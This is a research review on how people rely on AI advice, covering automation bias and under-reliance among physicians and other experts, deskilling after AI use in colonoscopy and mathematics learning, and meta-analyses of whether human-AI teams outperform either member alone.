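Doctors who have also studied how AI fails might do better than those who know only medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of them had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

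Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in correct leading diagnoses on the flawed cases was about 29 points.

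Every group worked with ChatGPT's recommendations, so some of that gap reflects how much correct advice helped the first group. Every group had also been trained, so, as Sánchez notes, the trial cannot show whether the training helped. It shows only that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from wrong advice. They might have done no better with a human adviser. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

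Doctors may be more independent in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classification analysis barely distinguished the two sets, which is evidence against wholesale copying. However, the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

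### Specialists who dismiss correct advice

The opposite error appears in an experiment reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In it, 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and the sources it cited, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

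When the physicians were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases, or 64%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. They were therefore nearly twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people switched to correct and wrong advice about equally often. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the physicians clearly had some ability to tell correct advice from wrong.

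The physicians would still have done better by accepting every AI answer. The paper's counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), about five points better than the physicians did with its help. In 219 cases, either the physician or the AI was right at first, but not both. Following the AI in all of these would have given 171 correct answers, while the physicians got 141 using their own judgement.

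These specialists rejected 61 correct answers from the AI and replaced 17 correct answers of their own with its wrong ones. They erred mainly by trusting the AI too little, like the radiologists who underweighted AI predictions. But nobody had told them how accurate this AI was. Specialists have some reason to prefer their own answers to those of an unfamiliar system, and the experiment gave them no feedback that might have changed their minds.

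If these physicians had accepted every answer the AI gave, they would have lost the 31 correct answers they kept when it disagreed, but gained the 61 correct answers of the AI's that they rejected. With a weaker AI, they could have got more answers right by relying on their own judgement.

### Spotting an error without acting on it

Recognising that an AI is wrong may have little effect on experts' decisions. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, creating 26 usable planted errors.

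The raters often noticed the planted errors, disagreeing with 44% of them and with 10% of the scores that were close to correct. Suspicion this accurate is barely worth acting on in the earlier example, where the AI is right 85% of the time and the user 60%. A planted error would get a lower agreement rating than a correct score about 77% of the time. But the raters were told to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, and people using AI at work may not get such a reminder.

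Their revisions were much less discriminating. They changed 17% of their ratings after seeing a correct AI score and 21% after seeing a planted error. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. Keeping a rating is right if it was already sound, and where the AI was right, many raters may have had nothing to correct. The low revision rates are therefore weak evidence of stubbornness. It is more troubling that the raters changed their ratings about as often after scores they tended to doubt as after scores they tended to believe.

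With the unaltered scores, the AI seems to have helped somewhat. The raters' average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But a researcher had looked at the AI's comments when setting those reference ratings, which may have favoured revisions towards the AI. The improvement was smaller when measured against a consensus of the raters' original scores.

In medicine too, people who know the right answer do not always act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw breast images with misleading AI estimates of risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they put the image in the correct BI-RADS category, they changed their recommendation for the patient to fit the AI's estimate. The reverse, a wrong category with the right recommendation, occurred in 4.3% of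 evaluations. A test of whether the trainees could spot the AI's error would have missed the cases where they classified the image correctly but deferred to the AI on what to recommend.

### Real and self-perceived expertise

Researchers define experts by their years of practice, profession, self-rated skill, or performance on the task without AI. Only the last directly measures how well a person can do the task.

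In skin-disease experiments by Xu and colleagues, the people who deferred most to the AI were the worst performers without it, Zewe reports in the MIT article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Some of that deference was sensible because the AI was much more accurate than they were, but the weakest performers are also likely to be the least able to notice its errors.

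People's own ratings of their expertise may be less informative. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) compared 61 dermatologists' ratings of their own skill in dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification) with how much they improved when an AI explained its predictions. The two were practically unrelated (a correlation of −0.08). This evidence is indirect, because the comparison measured improvement with explanations rather than resistance to wrong answers.

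Feeling like an expert can make people reject advice whether or not they have the skill to judge it. The quiz teams described earlier missed correct advice mostly when they were confident in a wrong answer. An AI can also create this feeling. Zewe reports that lay users were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had helped them. Columbia DBMI says this makes work harder for doctors, who must diagnose a patient while talking them out of a chatbot's mistaken diagnosis. Overreliance on the chatbot may then lead the patient to reject the doctor's correct diagnosis.

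People can also mistake expertise in one subject for expertise in another. One of the videos in the *EduPanel* experiment explained meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched the video without AI, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake. The raters knew about teaching but were lay users on this point. The researchers had excluded planted errors that required outside knowledge to spot, so the fact that raters caught 44% of the others does not show that they would catch an AI making a mistake like this one.

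## Does judgement improve or decline with repeated use?

People can learn how far to trust an AI within a few rounds if they find out right after each answer whether it was correct. In everyday use they seldom find out, so someone may use a chatbot for years and still have little idea when it is wrong. Relying on AI may also erode the knowledge people need to judge its answers, though the evidence is mixed.

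### What users need in order to learn

To get better at judging a system's answers, users need to find out soon afterwards which ones were wrong. The errors must also be common enough to learn from and follow a pattern users can recognise.

In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants quickly grew warier of an AI that was always wrong when they saw the right answers. The researchers had predicted that people would grow warier even without this feedback, partly because the early conversations covered questions on which participants were very confident, but this did not happen. They point out that such feedback may be rare outside the laboratory. When the advice concerns money, diet or a career, the result may come too late to teach people much.

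Patterns in an AI's errors can also be hard to find. A driver can learn that a fuel gauge sticks when the tank is nearly empty. It is less clear what anyone could learn from the chatbot in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, which gave opposite advice to two people who described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. If the developer replaces the model, whatever users have learned may no longer apply.

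Rare errors cause a different problem. The table assumes, as before, that users are right 60% of the time when they replace an answer they suspect. It also assumes that they learn the truth about 100 of the AI's answers.

| AI's accuracy | Errors seen, on average | Chance of seeing no errors | How much more often users must suspect wrong answers than correct ones for overriding to help |
|---|---|---|---|
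| 85% | 15 | Almost zero | 3.8 times |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 12.7 times |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 66 times |

Users of a more accurate AI get less practice at spotting errors, and they need more skill to improve on its answers. Practice is even scarcer in everyday use. Someone who asks a 99% accurate system ten questions a day, and learns the truth about one answer in ten, will discover an error about once every 100 days.

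### Feedback that leaves opinions unchanged

Even when people get feedback after every answer, they often don't change their stated opinion of an AI. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each saw 30 AI answers about grammar, travel planning and the content of images. After each answer, participants decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, they gave exactly the same estimate as before.

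This looks like a failure to learn, but often it was probably close to correct. The researchers compared participants with a formula that treats an initial opinion as if it came from some number of earlier answers, S:

New estimate = (S × initial estimate + correct answers seen) ÷ (S + all answers seen)

Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, and holds this view as firmly as if they had seen ten answers, eight of them correct. After one more correct answer, their estimate should rise to 9 ÷ 11, or 81.8%. After a wrong answer instead, it should fall to 8 ÷ 11, or 72.7%. A person who thinks in round numbers would reasonably stay at 80% after the correct answer, but not after the wrong one.

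On average, participants' estimates moved about half as far as the formula implied. The estimates that moved at all went about 95% as far, but that figure overstates how well participants did because it leaves out everyone who should have moved and didn't. Biswas and colleagues warn that people may change their minds slightly without changing their number, so the experiment does not show how much they had learned.

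To discriminate, people also have to learn which kinds of answer tend to be wrong, and they get far fewer examples of each kind.

### Trust after early and late errors

By the same formula, an error should lower a person's estimate more when it comes early. If the first answer is wrong, the person in the example should lower their estimate by 7.3 points. If the error comes after 20 correct answers, they should lower it by only 3 points, from 93.3% to 90.3%. Someone who sees the error first and then 20 correct answers should also end up at 90.3%, because the order doesn't affect the final estimate. In practice, someone who sees an early error may give up on the system and never see the correct answers that would raise their estimate again.

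In a prediction experiment reported in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people's trust in the AI and their accuracy generally rose over time when they saw the outcomes. But when they had trusted the AI and it did worse than they would have done alone, they trusted it less on the next task. Their predictions also got worse, since the AI was better than they were on average. The analysis was exploratory, so it is only suggestive evidence that one bad experience leads people to reject good advice.

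Trust can also recover when it shouldn't. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a study of robots that help people with physical care, ratings of a bathing robot fell when it first made errors, then returned almost to their starting level although the robot kept making mistakes. The cause is unclear, and participants may have thought the mistakes were minor. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues also seemed to stop being wary after a single task with correct code.

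Swings like these could lead the same person to make both kinds of error. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that people reject more correct answers when their trust is low and accept more wrong ones when it is high. These studies are still weak evidence about whether the timing of the AI's errors matters. A proper test would show one group an error early and another group the same error later, then follow both long enough to see whether any difference lasts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists changes in reliance over time among the field's less explored topics.

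### Judges who went back to old habits

Outside the laboratory, people may follow a new tool at first but follow it less over time. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson studied more than one million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made statistical risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. Judges significantly changed how they set bail but released only slightly more defendants before trial. These changes eroded over time as judges returned to their previous habits. An evaluation that covered only the first months would have overstated the law's effect.

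In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report something similar in Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but appeared to use the scores less over time.

One possible reason is that judges get one-sided feedback. They may well hear about it when someone they released commits a crime, but nobody finds out whether someone they detained would have stayed out of trouble. So whatever the quality of the tool, judges learn from experience about the dangers of release but not about needless detention.

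The drift may not have been a mistake. In Kentucky, more defendants missed court dates or committed crimes before trial once the assessments became mandatory, so judges had some reason to reconsider them. In the journal version of the Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe judges as systematically departing from the algorithm's recommendations in ways that suggest they had other aims. A judge who gives a young defendant a second chance despite a high score may accept the score as accurate but think other things matter more.

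### Endoscopists before and after AI

Repeated use could also make people worse at the task, and so less able to notice the AI's mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres from about three months before and three months after the centres introduced AI software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the software was used, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The share of unaided examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from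 28.4% (226 of 795) before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) after it.

The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, trials that compare examinations with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors' unaided examinations will be worse than they were before they started using AI.

However, AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The result held after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The doctors may also have been more rushed, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

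The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate before the doctors had the software, although a meta-analysis of 20 trials had found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points. The doctors may have become less attentive even when the software was on, or the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find.

"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word for what happened. To rule out ordinary changes over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much within a few months. The same argument counts against AI having destroyed their skills in that time. A lapse of attention fits better and might be easier to reverse.

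A later trial in Norway supports this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

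| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first and last phases. Among experienced doctors, the odds of a finding were 0.93 times as high after AI as before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range excludes a drop as large as the Polish one (odds ratio 0.69).

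Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. So any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors had up to two more years of practice by the end of the study, which could have hidden a loss.

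### Study time and mathematics

Students who use AI while learning may never gain the knowledge they need to judge its answers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* analysed 3.2 million interactions from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to read and manipulate a graph on the screen.

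In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, but did not detectably change among fifth-graders, who probably have less freedom to use chatbots. In separate placement tests, students also answered word problems faster, but only when unsupervised.

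The platform assigned some of the placement test questions at random. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, so a student who would once have had a 60% chance of getting such a problem right would now have a chance of about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were getting the answers from AI.

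The study did not observe anyone using AI, and the figures for study time and test results come from different groups of students. The estimate of lost knowledge is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. Still, it is hard to think of an explanation other than AI use for results that get worse under supervision and better without it.

The paper also cites a trial with consistent results, in which Bastani and colleagues had about 1,000 high-school students practise mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Students with access did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Neither study tested whether students became worse at spotting an AI's mistakes, but someone who cannot solve a problem alone has fewer ways to tell that a solution is wrong.

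### When people learn from AI

AI can also leave people more capable. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection performed better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. A larger gap in the evidence is that few studies follow the same people before, during and after they use AI, as the Norwegian trial did.

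*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) cites a study by Lira and colleagues in which people wrote better without help after practising with AI. The results may differ from the mathematics trial's because of how people used the AI, since a student can study a model's improved draft or copy its answer. But the studies also differ in their participants, tasks and designs, so comparing them cannot show why the results differ.

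People may learn an AI's mistakes as well as its strengths. The same paper describes a study by Vicente and colleagues in which medical trainees received advice from an AI with a systematic bias. When the trainees later made decisions without the AI, they reproduced its bias, but they were also slightly more accurate on cases that it had judged correctly. They may have learned something about the cases, or just become more inclined to give one answer than another. Either way, the AI's advice kept influencing their decisions after they stopped receiving it.

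## What do the two errors cost a human-AI team?

When a person sees an AI's answer and then decides on the final one, the two form a human-AI team. The team can end up right in two ways. The AI is right and the person ends up right too, or the AI is wrong and the person ends up right anyway. The team's accuracy, T, is the sum of the two:

T = a·k + (1 − a)·r

Here a is the AI's accuracy, k is the retention rate and r is the correction rate. Unwarranted rejection lowers k, and overreliance lowers r.

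The AI alone would score a, so the team beats it only if T is greater than a. Subtracting a·k from both sides gives the condition:

(1 − a)·r > a·(1 − k)

The left side is the share of all questions on which the person corrects the AI, and the right side is the share on which the person replaces the AI's correct answer with a wrong one.

Suppose an AI is 90% accurate, and its user corrects 30% of its errors and keeps 97% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 questions, the AI gets 900 right. The user wrongly rejects 27 of those answers and corrects 30 of the 100 errors, so the team gets 903 right, or 90.3%, slightly better than the AI alone.

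If the same user works with an AI that is 99% accurate, the AI makes only ten errors, and the user corrects three of them. At the same retention rate, the user loses about 30 of the 990 correct answers, and the team scores 96.3%. The team would beat this AI only if the user lost fewer than three correct answers, or about 0.3% of them, compared with a limit of 3.3% for the weaker AI.

How often a user accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones may change when the AI improves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, which is a particular worry for people who oversee AI work beyond their own knowledge. People may also put in less effort. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

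### When one error does more harm than the other

The formula counts all errors equally, but they may not be equally harmful. If M is the harm from leaving a wrong AI answer in place and R is the harm from losing a correct one, the person's involvement does more good than harm when:

(1 − a)·r·M > a·(1 − k)·R

With the 99% accurate AI, the user corrects three errors but rejects about 30 correct answers. Including the user therefore reduces harm if a missed error does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless rejection. Suppose the AI reads scans, its errors are missed cancers, and each needless rejection gives a healthy patient one extra scan. Catching three cancers is probably worth 30 extra scans, even though the team is 2.7 points less accurate than the AI alone. But if the user is rejecting correct cancer warnings, the needless rejections are also missed cancers, and the AI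 should work alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) similarly argue in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* that it may be worth keeping people involved in radiology and bail decisions if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. This only works if people catch those errors in particular, and a correction rate averaged over all errors doesn't show whether they do. For example, the breast-screening readers described earlier found far fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they worked with it than without it.

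Overall accuracy can be a poor measure of harm, as a large Swedish trial shows. Sánchez reports that among about 106,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The additional 1.4 cancers found per 1,000 women matter a great deal to the women who have them, but raise overall accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it is evidence that AI support improved on standard reading (augmentation), but not that radiologists and AI together did better than either alone (synergy).

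### What experiments find on average

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues averaged 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer meta-analysis by the same researchers, uses AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. It covers only generative AI and includes almost none of the same experiments.

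| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation (team compared with person alone) | 0.64, from 370 results | 0.53, from 1,955 results |
| Synergy (team compared with the better of the two alone) | −0.23, from 370 results | −0.35, from 171 results |

These numbers are effect sizes called Hedges' g, which express the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, an augmentation of 0.53 means people with AI score 5.3 points higher on average than people without it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. A synergy of −0.35 means the team scores 3.5 points lower on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

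Someone who has to do a task anyway will usually do it better with AI. But in the average experiment, an organisation that could also let the AI do the task alone would have got better results by using only the person or only the AI, whichever performed better.

The synergy figure in *AutoAnalysis* is the less certain of the two. It comes from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone, and those who did may have studied unusual tasks. Leaving out eight outliers changes it from −0.35 to −0.20. The comparison is also a little unfair to teams. Its baseline is the higher of the person's and the AI's scores in each experiment, which is slightly too high because luck helps decide which one scores higher.

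The augmentation figure may also be too high because small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, which could explain why smaller experiments reported larger benefits. Both figures average very different outcomes, such as speed, accuracy and creative quality, and results varied widely between experiments. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, although a second AI model checked the numbers taken from 30 papers and found no errors.

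Still, two nearly separate sets of experiments, one mostly with older kinds of AI and the other with generative AI, showed the same pattern. This is fairly good evidence that human-AI teams in this kind of experiment tend to do worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever is better.

Real teams may do better, because these experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 questions and no practice, and did not tell participants which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback. Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The gap was widest when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. However, none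 of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap, and people at work often get no feedback either.

### Who is better at the task

In the 2024 meta-analysis, human-AI teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI, with a synergy of 0.46. When the AI was better, the teams did worse than the AI alone, with a synergy of −0.54.

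Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI, illustrate the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people lost four more correct answers per 100 by rejecting the AI's answers than they gained by correcting its errors. With the birds, they must have ended up right on at least 63% of the AI's errors, and on more if they rejected any of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, people who use AI because they lack the knowledge to do a task themselves would also be worse at deciding when to trust it.

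*AutoAnalysis* also found that people gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were. So people who are weak at a task have the most to gain from an AI, but if they have the final say, they are the most likely to make the result worse than the AI's own answer.

### Doctors with a language model

The best-known example of a team falling short comes from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases adapted from real patients. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored their three leading diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final diagnosis and their proposed next steps.

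In one trial, physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The estimated difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one.

This doesn't mean GPT-4 would have been a better doctor. Physicians had already examined the patients and written up the relevant findings, which is a large part of diagnosis. The scoring also rewarded thorough written answers, which a model produces more easily than a physician with ten minutes per case. The researchers had refined the prompt they used when testing GPT-4 by itself, whereas 16 of the 25 physicians who had access to it used language models less than once a month, if at all. Some of them may have failed to get good answers from it, like the lay users who gave chatbots incomplete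 descriptions of their symptoms.

A follow-up trial made that problem less likely. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 physicians worked on the same kind of cases, and a member of the research team showed them how to paste the whole case into a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the model's analysis before answering, while others answered first and then received a summary of where the model agreed and disagreed with them. Both groups scored higher than physicians with conventional resources, and the order made no significant difference to the overall score.

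*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5. Its 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could name up to three diagnoses for each difficult case.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
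| Everett and colleagues, reasoning score | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, correct diagnosis among three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The follow-up paper gives one figure for the AI alone in its results and the other in its abstract. Neither differs significantly from the physicians' scores with AI, but both are based on only 30 AI responses, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

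In the nephrology trial, doctors erred more often by failing to accept the AI's correct suggestions than by accepting its wrong ones. They were wrong at first in 178 cases where the AI's suggestion was correct, and they ended up right in 85 of these and stayed wrong in 93. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The scoring partly explains this difference, because doctors could list three diagnoses and so could often add the AI's without dropping their own. But that should also have made correct suggestions easy to accept, and the doctors still failed to accept them more than half the time.

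Other trials have found benefits of different sizes. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on five cases about treatment rather than diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model got the leading diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Both trials measured augmentation, and the second result fits the pattern that weaker performers gain more.

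In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) ran an AI in the background even when doctors could not see it, to measure how often the doctors would have made its mistakes anyway. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' leading diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. So most of the matching errors would probably have happened anyway. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the AI.

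### When synergy is possible

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly when a team can beat both of its members on questions with two possible answers. They start with teams that never change an answer on which the person and the AI agree. Such a team achieves synergy if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- When the team sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong.
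- When the team sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than wrong.

If the AI is more accurate than the people, only the first condition matters, because the second follows from it. In that case, the first condition is equivalent to (1 − a)·r > a·(1 − k). People can meet both conditions while being less accurate than the AI overall, but they must be right more often than not when they overrule it.

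Campagner and colleagues also publish counts from seven clinical studies in which doctors answered, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. Five of the studies used a simulated AI. The retention and correction rates below come from those counts. The last column is the correction rate the doctors would have needed to match the AI's accuracy, given how many of its correct answers they rejected.

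| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Retention | Correction | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 80% | 66% | 81% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 83% | 29% | 40% |
| Bleeding risk on bowel video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 84% | 49% | 82% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 39% | 42% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 89% | 86% | 39% |
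| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 90% | 63% | 41% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 95% | 42% | 15% |

The last three teams achieved synergy, and they were also the three in which the doctors were better than the AI. Correcting many of the AI's errors was not enough to beat it. The doctors who read knee scans ended up right on 66% of the AI's errors, but they ended up wrong on a fifth of the cases it got right and did worse than the AI overall. Those who judged colorectal lesions corrected only 42% of the errors, but they ended up wrong on so few of the cases the AI got right that they beat it comfortably.

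In the four failures, doctors deferred to the AI too little, like the radiologists who gave an AI's predictions too little weight. Across those four studies, they gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 169 times, but stuck to a wrong answer when the AI was right 1,339 times. These counts, reported by Campagner and colleagues, fit too little deference better than the paper's own explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Encouraging these doctors to challenge the AI more often could have made their results worse, unless it also made them better at choosing when to do so.

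Synergy also requires the person and the AI to make different mistakes. In the ECG study, both were wrong in 20% of cases, so a team that always chose one of their two answers could have scored 80% at most. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) argues from a mathematical model that when errors overlap too much, no confidence-based method of choosing between the two answers can beat the better side alone. This result does not cover discussions in which a person and an AI reach an answer that neither had at the start.

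### Dividing the work

A team can avoid some of these losses by dividing a task between the person and the AI, so that the person doesn't have to spot errors in individual answers. Suppose an AI correctly answers 97% of 800 easy questions and 62% of 200 hard ones, or 90% overall. If a person who is right on 75% of the hard questions answers those and leaves the rest to the AI, the team scores 92.6%.

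The team has to know in advance which questions are hard for the AI. If the person took 200 questions at random and got 75% of them right, the team would score only 87%. The person also has to be better than the AI on the questions they take over, so this solution doesn't work for someone who knows less than the AI about every question.

Researchers have seldom tested such arrangements. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a serious loss to a large gain. *AutoAnalysis* found more augmentation and more synergy in experiments with some division of labour. However, it tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other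 ways. The finding is a good reason to run experiments that give all teams the same task and randomly assign some to divide it and others to have a person review everything the AI does.

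## Do explanations and sources help people judge an answer?

Many researchers have built AI systems that explain their answers, hoping that people would accept the answers with good reasons and reject those with bad ones. In early experiments, people did better with explained advice than alone, but the AI was much more accurate than they were. Anything that persuades people to accept more of such an AI's answers will raise their scores, even if it doesn't help them find its mistakes.

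In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 in each group passed the screening. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered law-school admission questions. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions right. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's verdict. For law-school questions, it was a short argument for the AI's choice. The researchers condensed the arguments for correct answers from a test-preparation book and wrote similar ones for the wrong answers.

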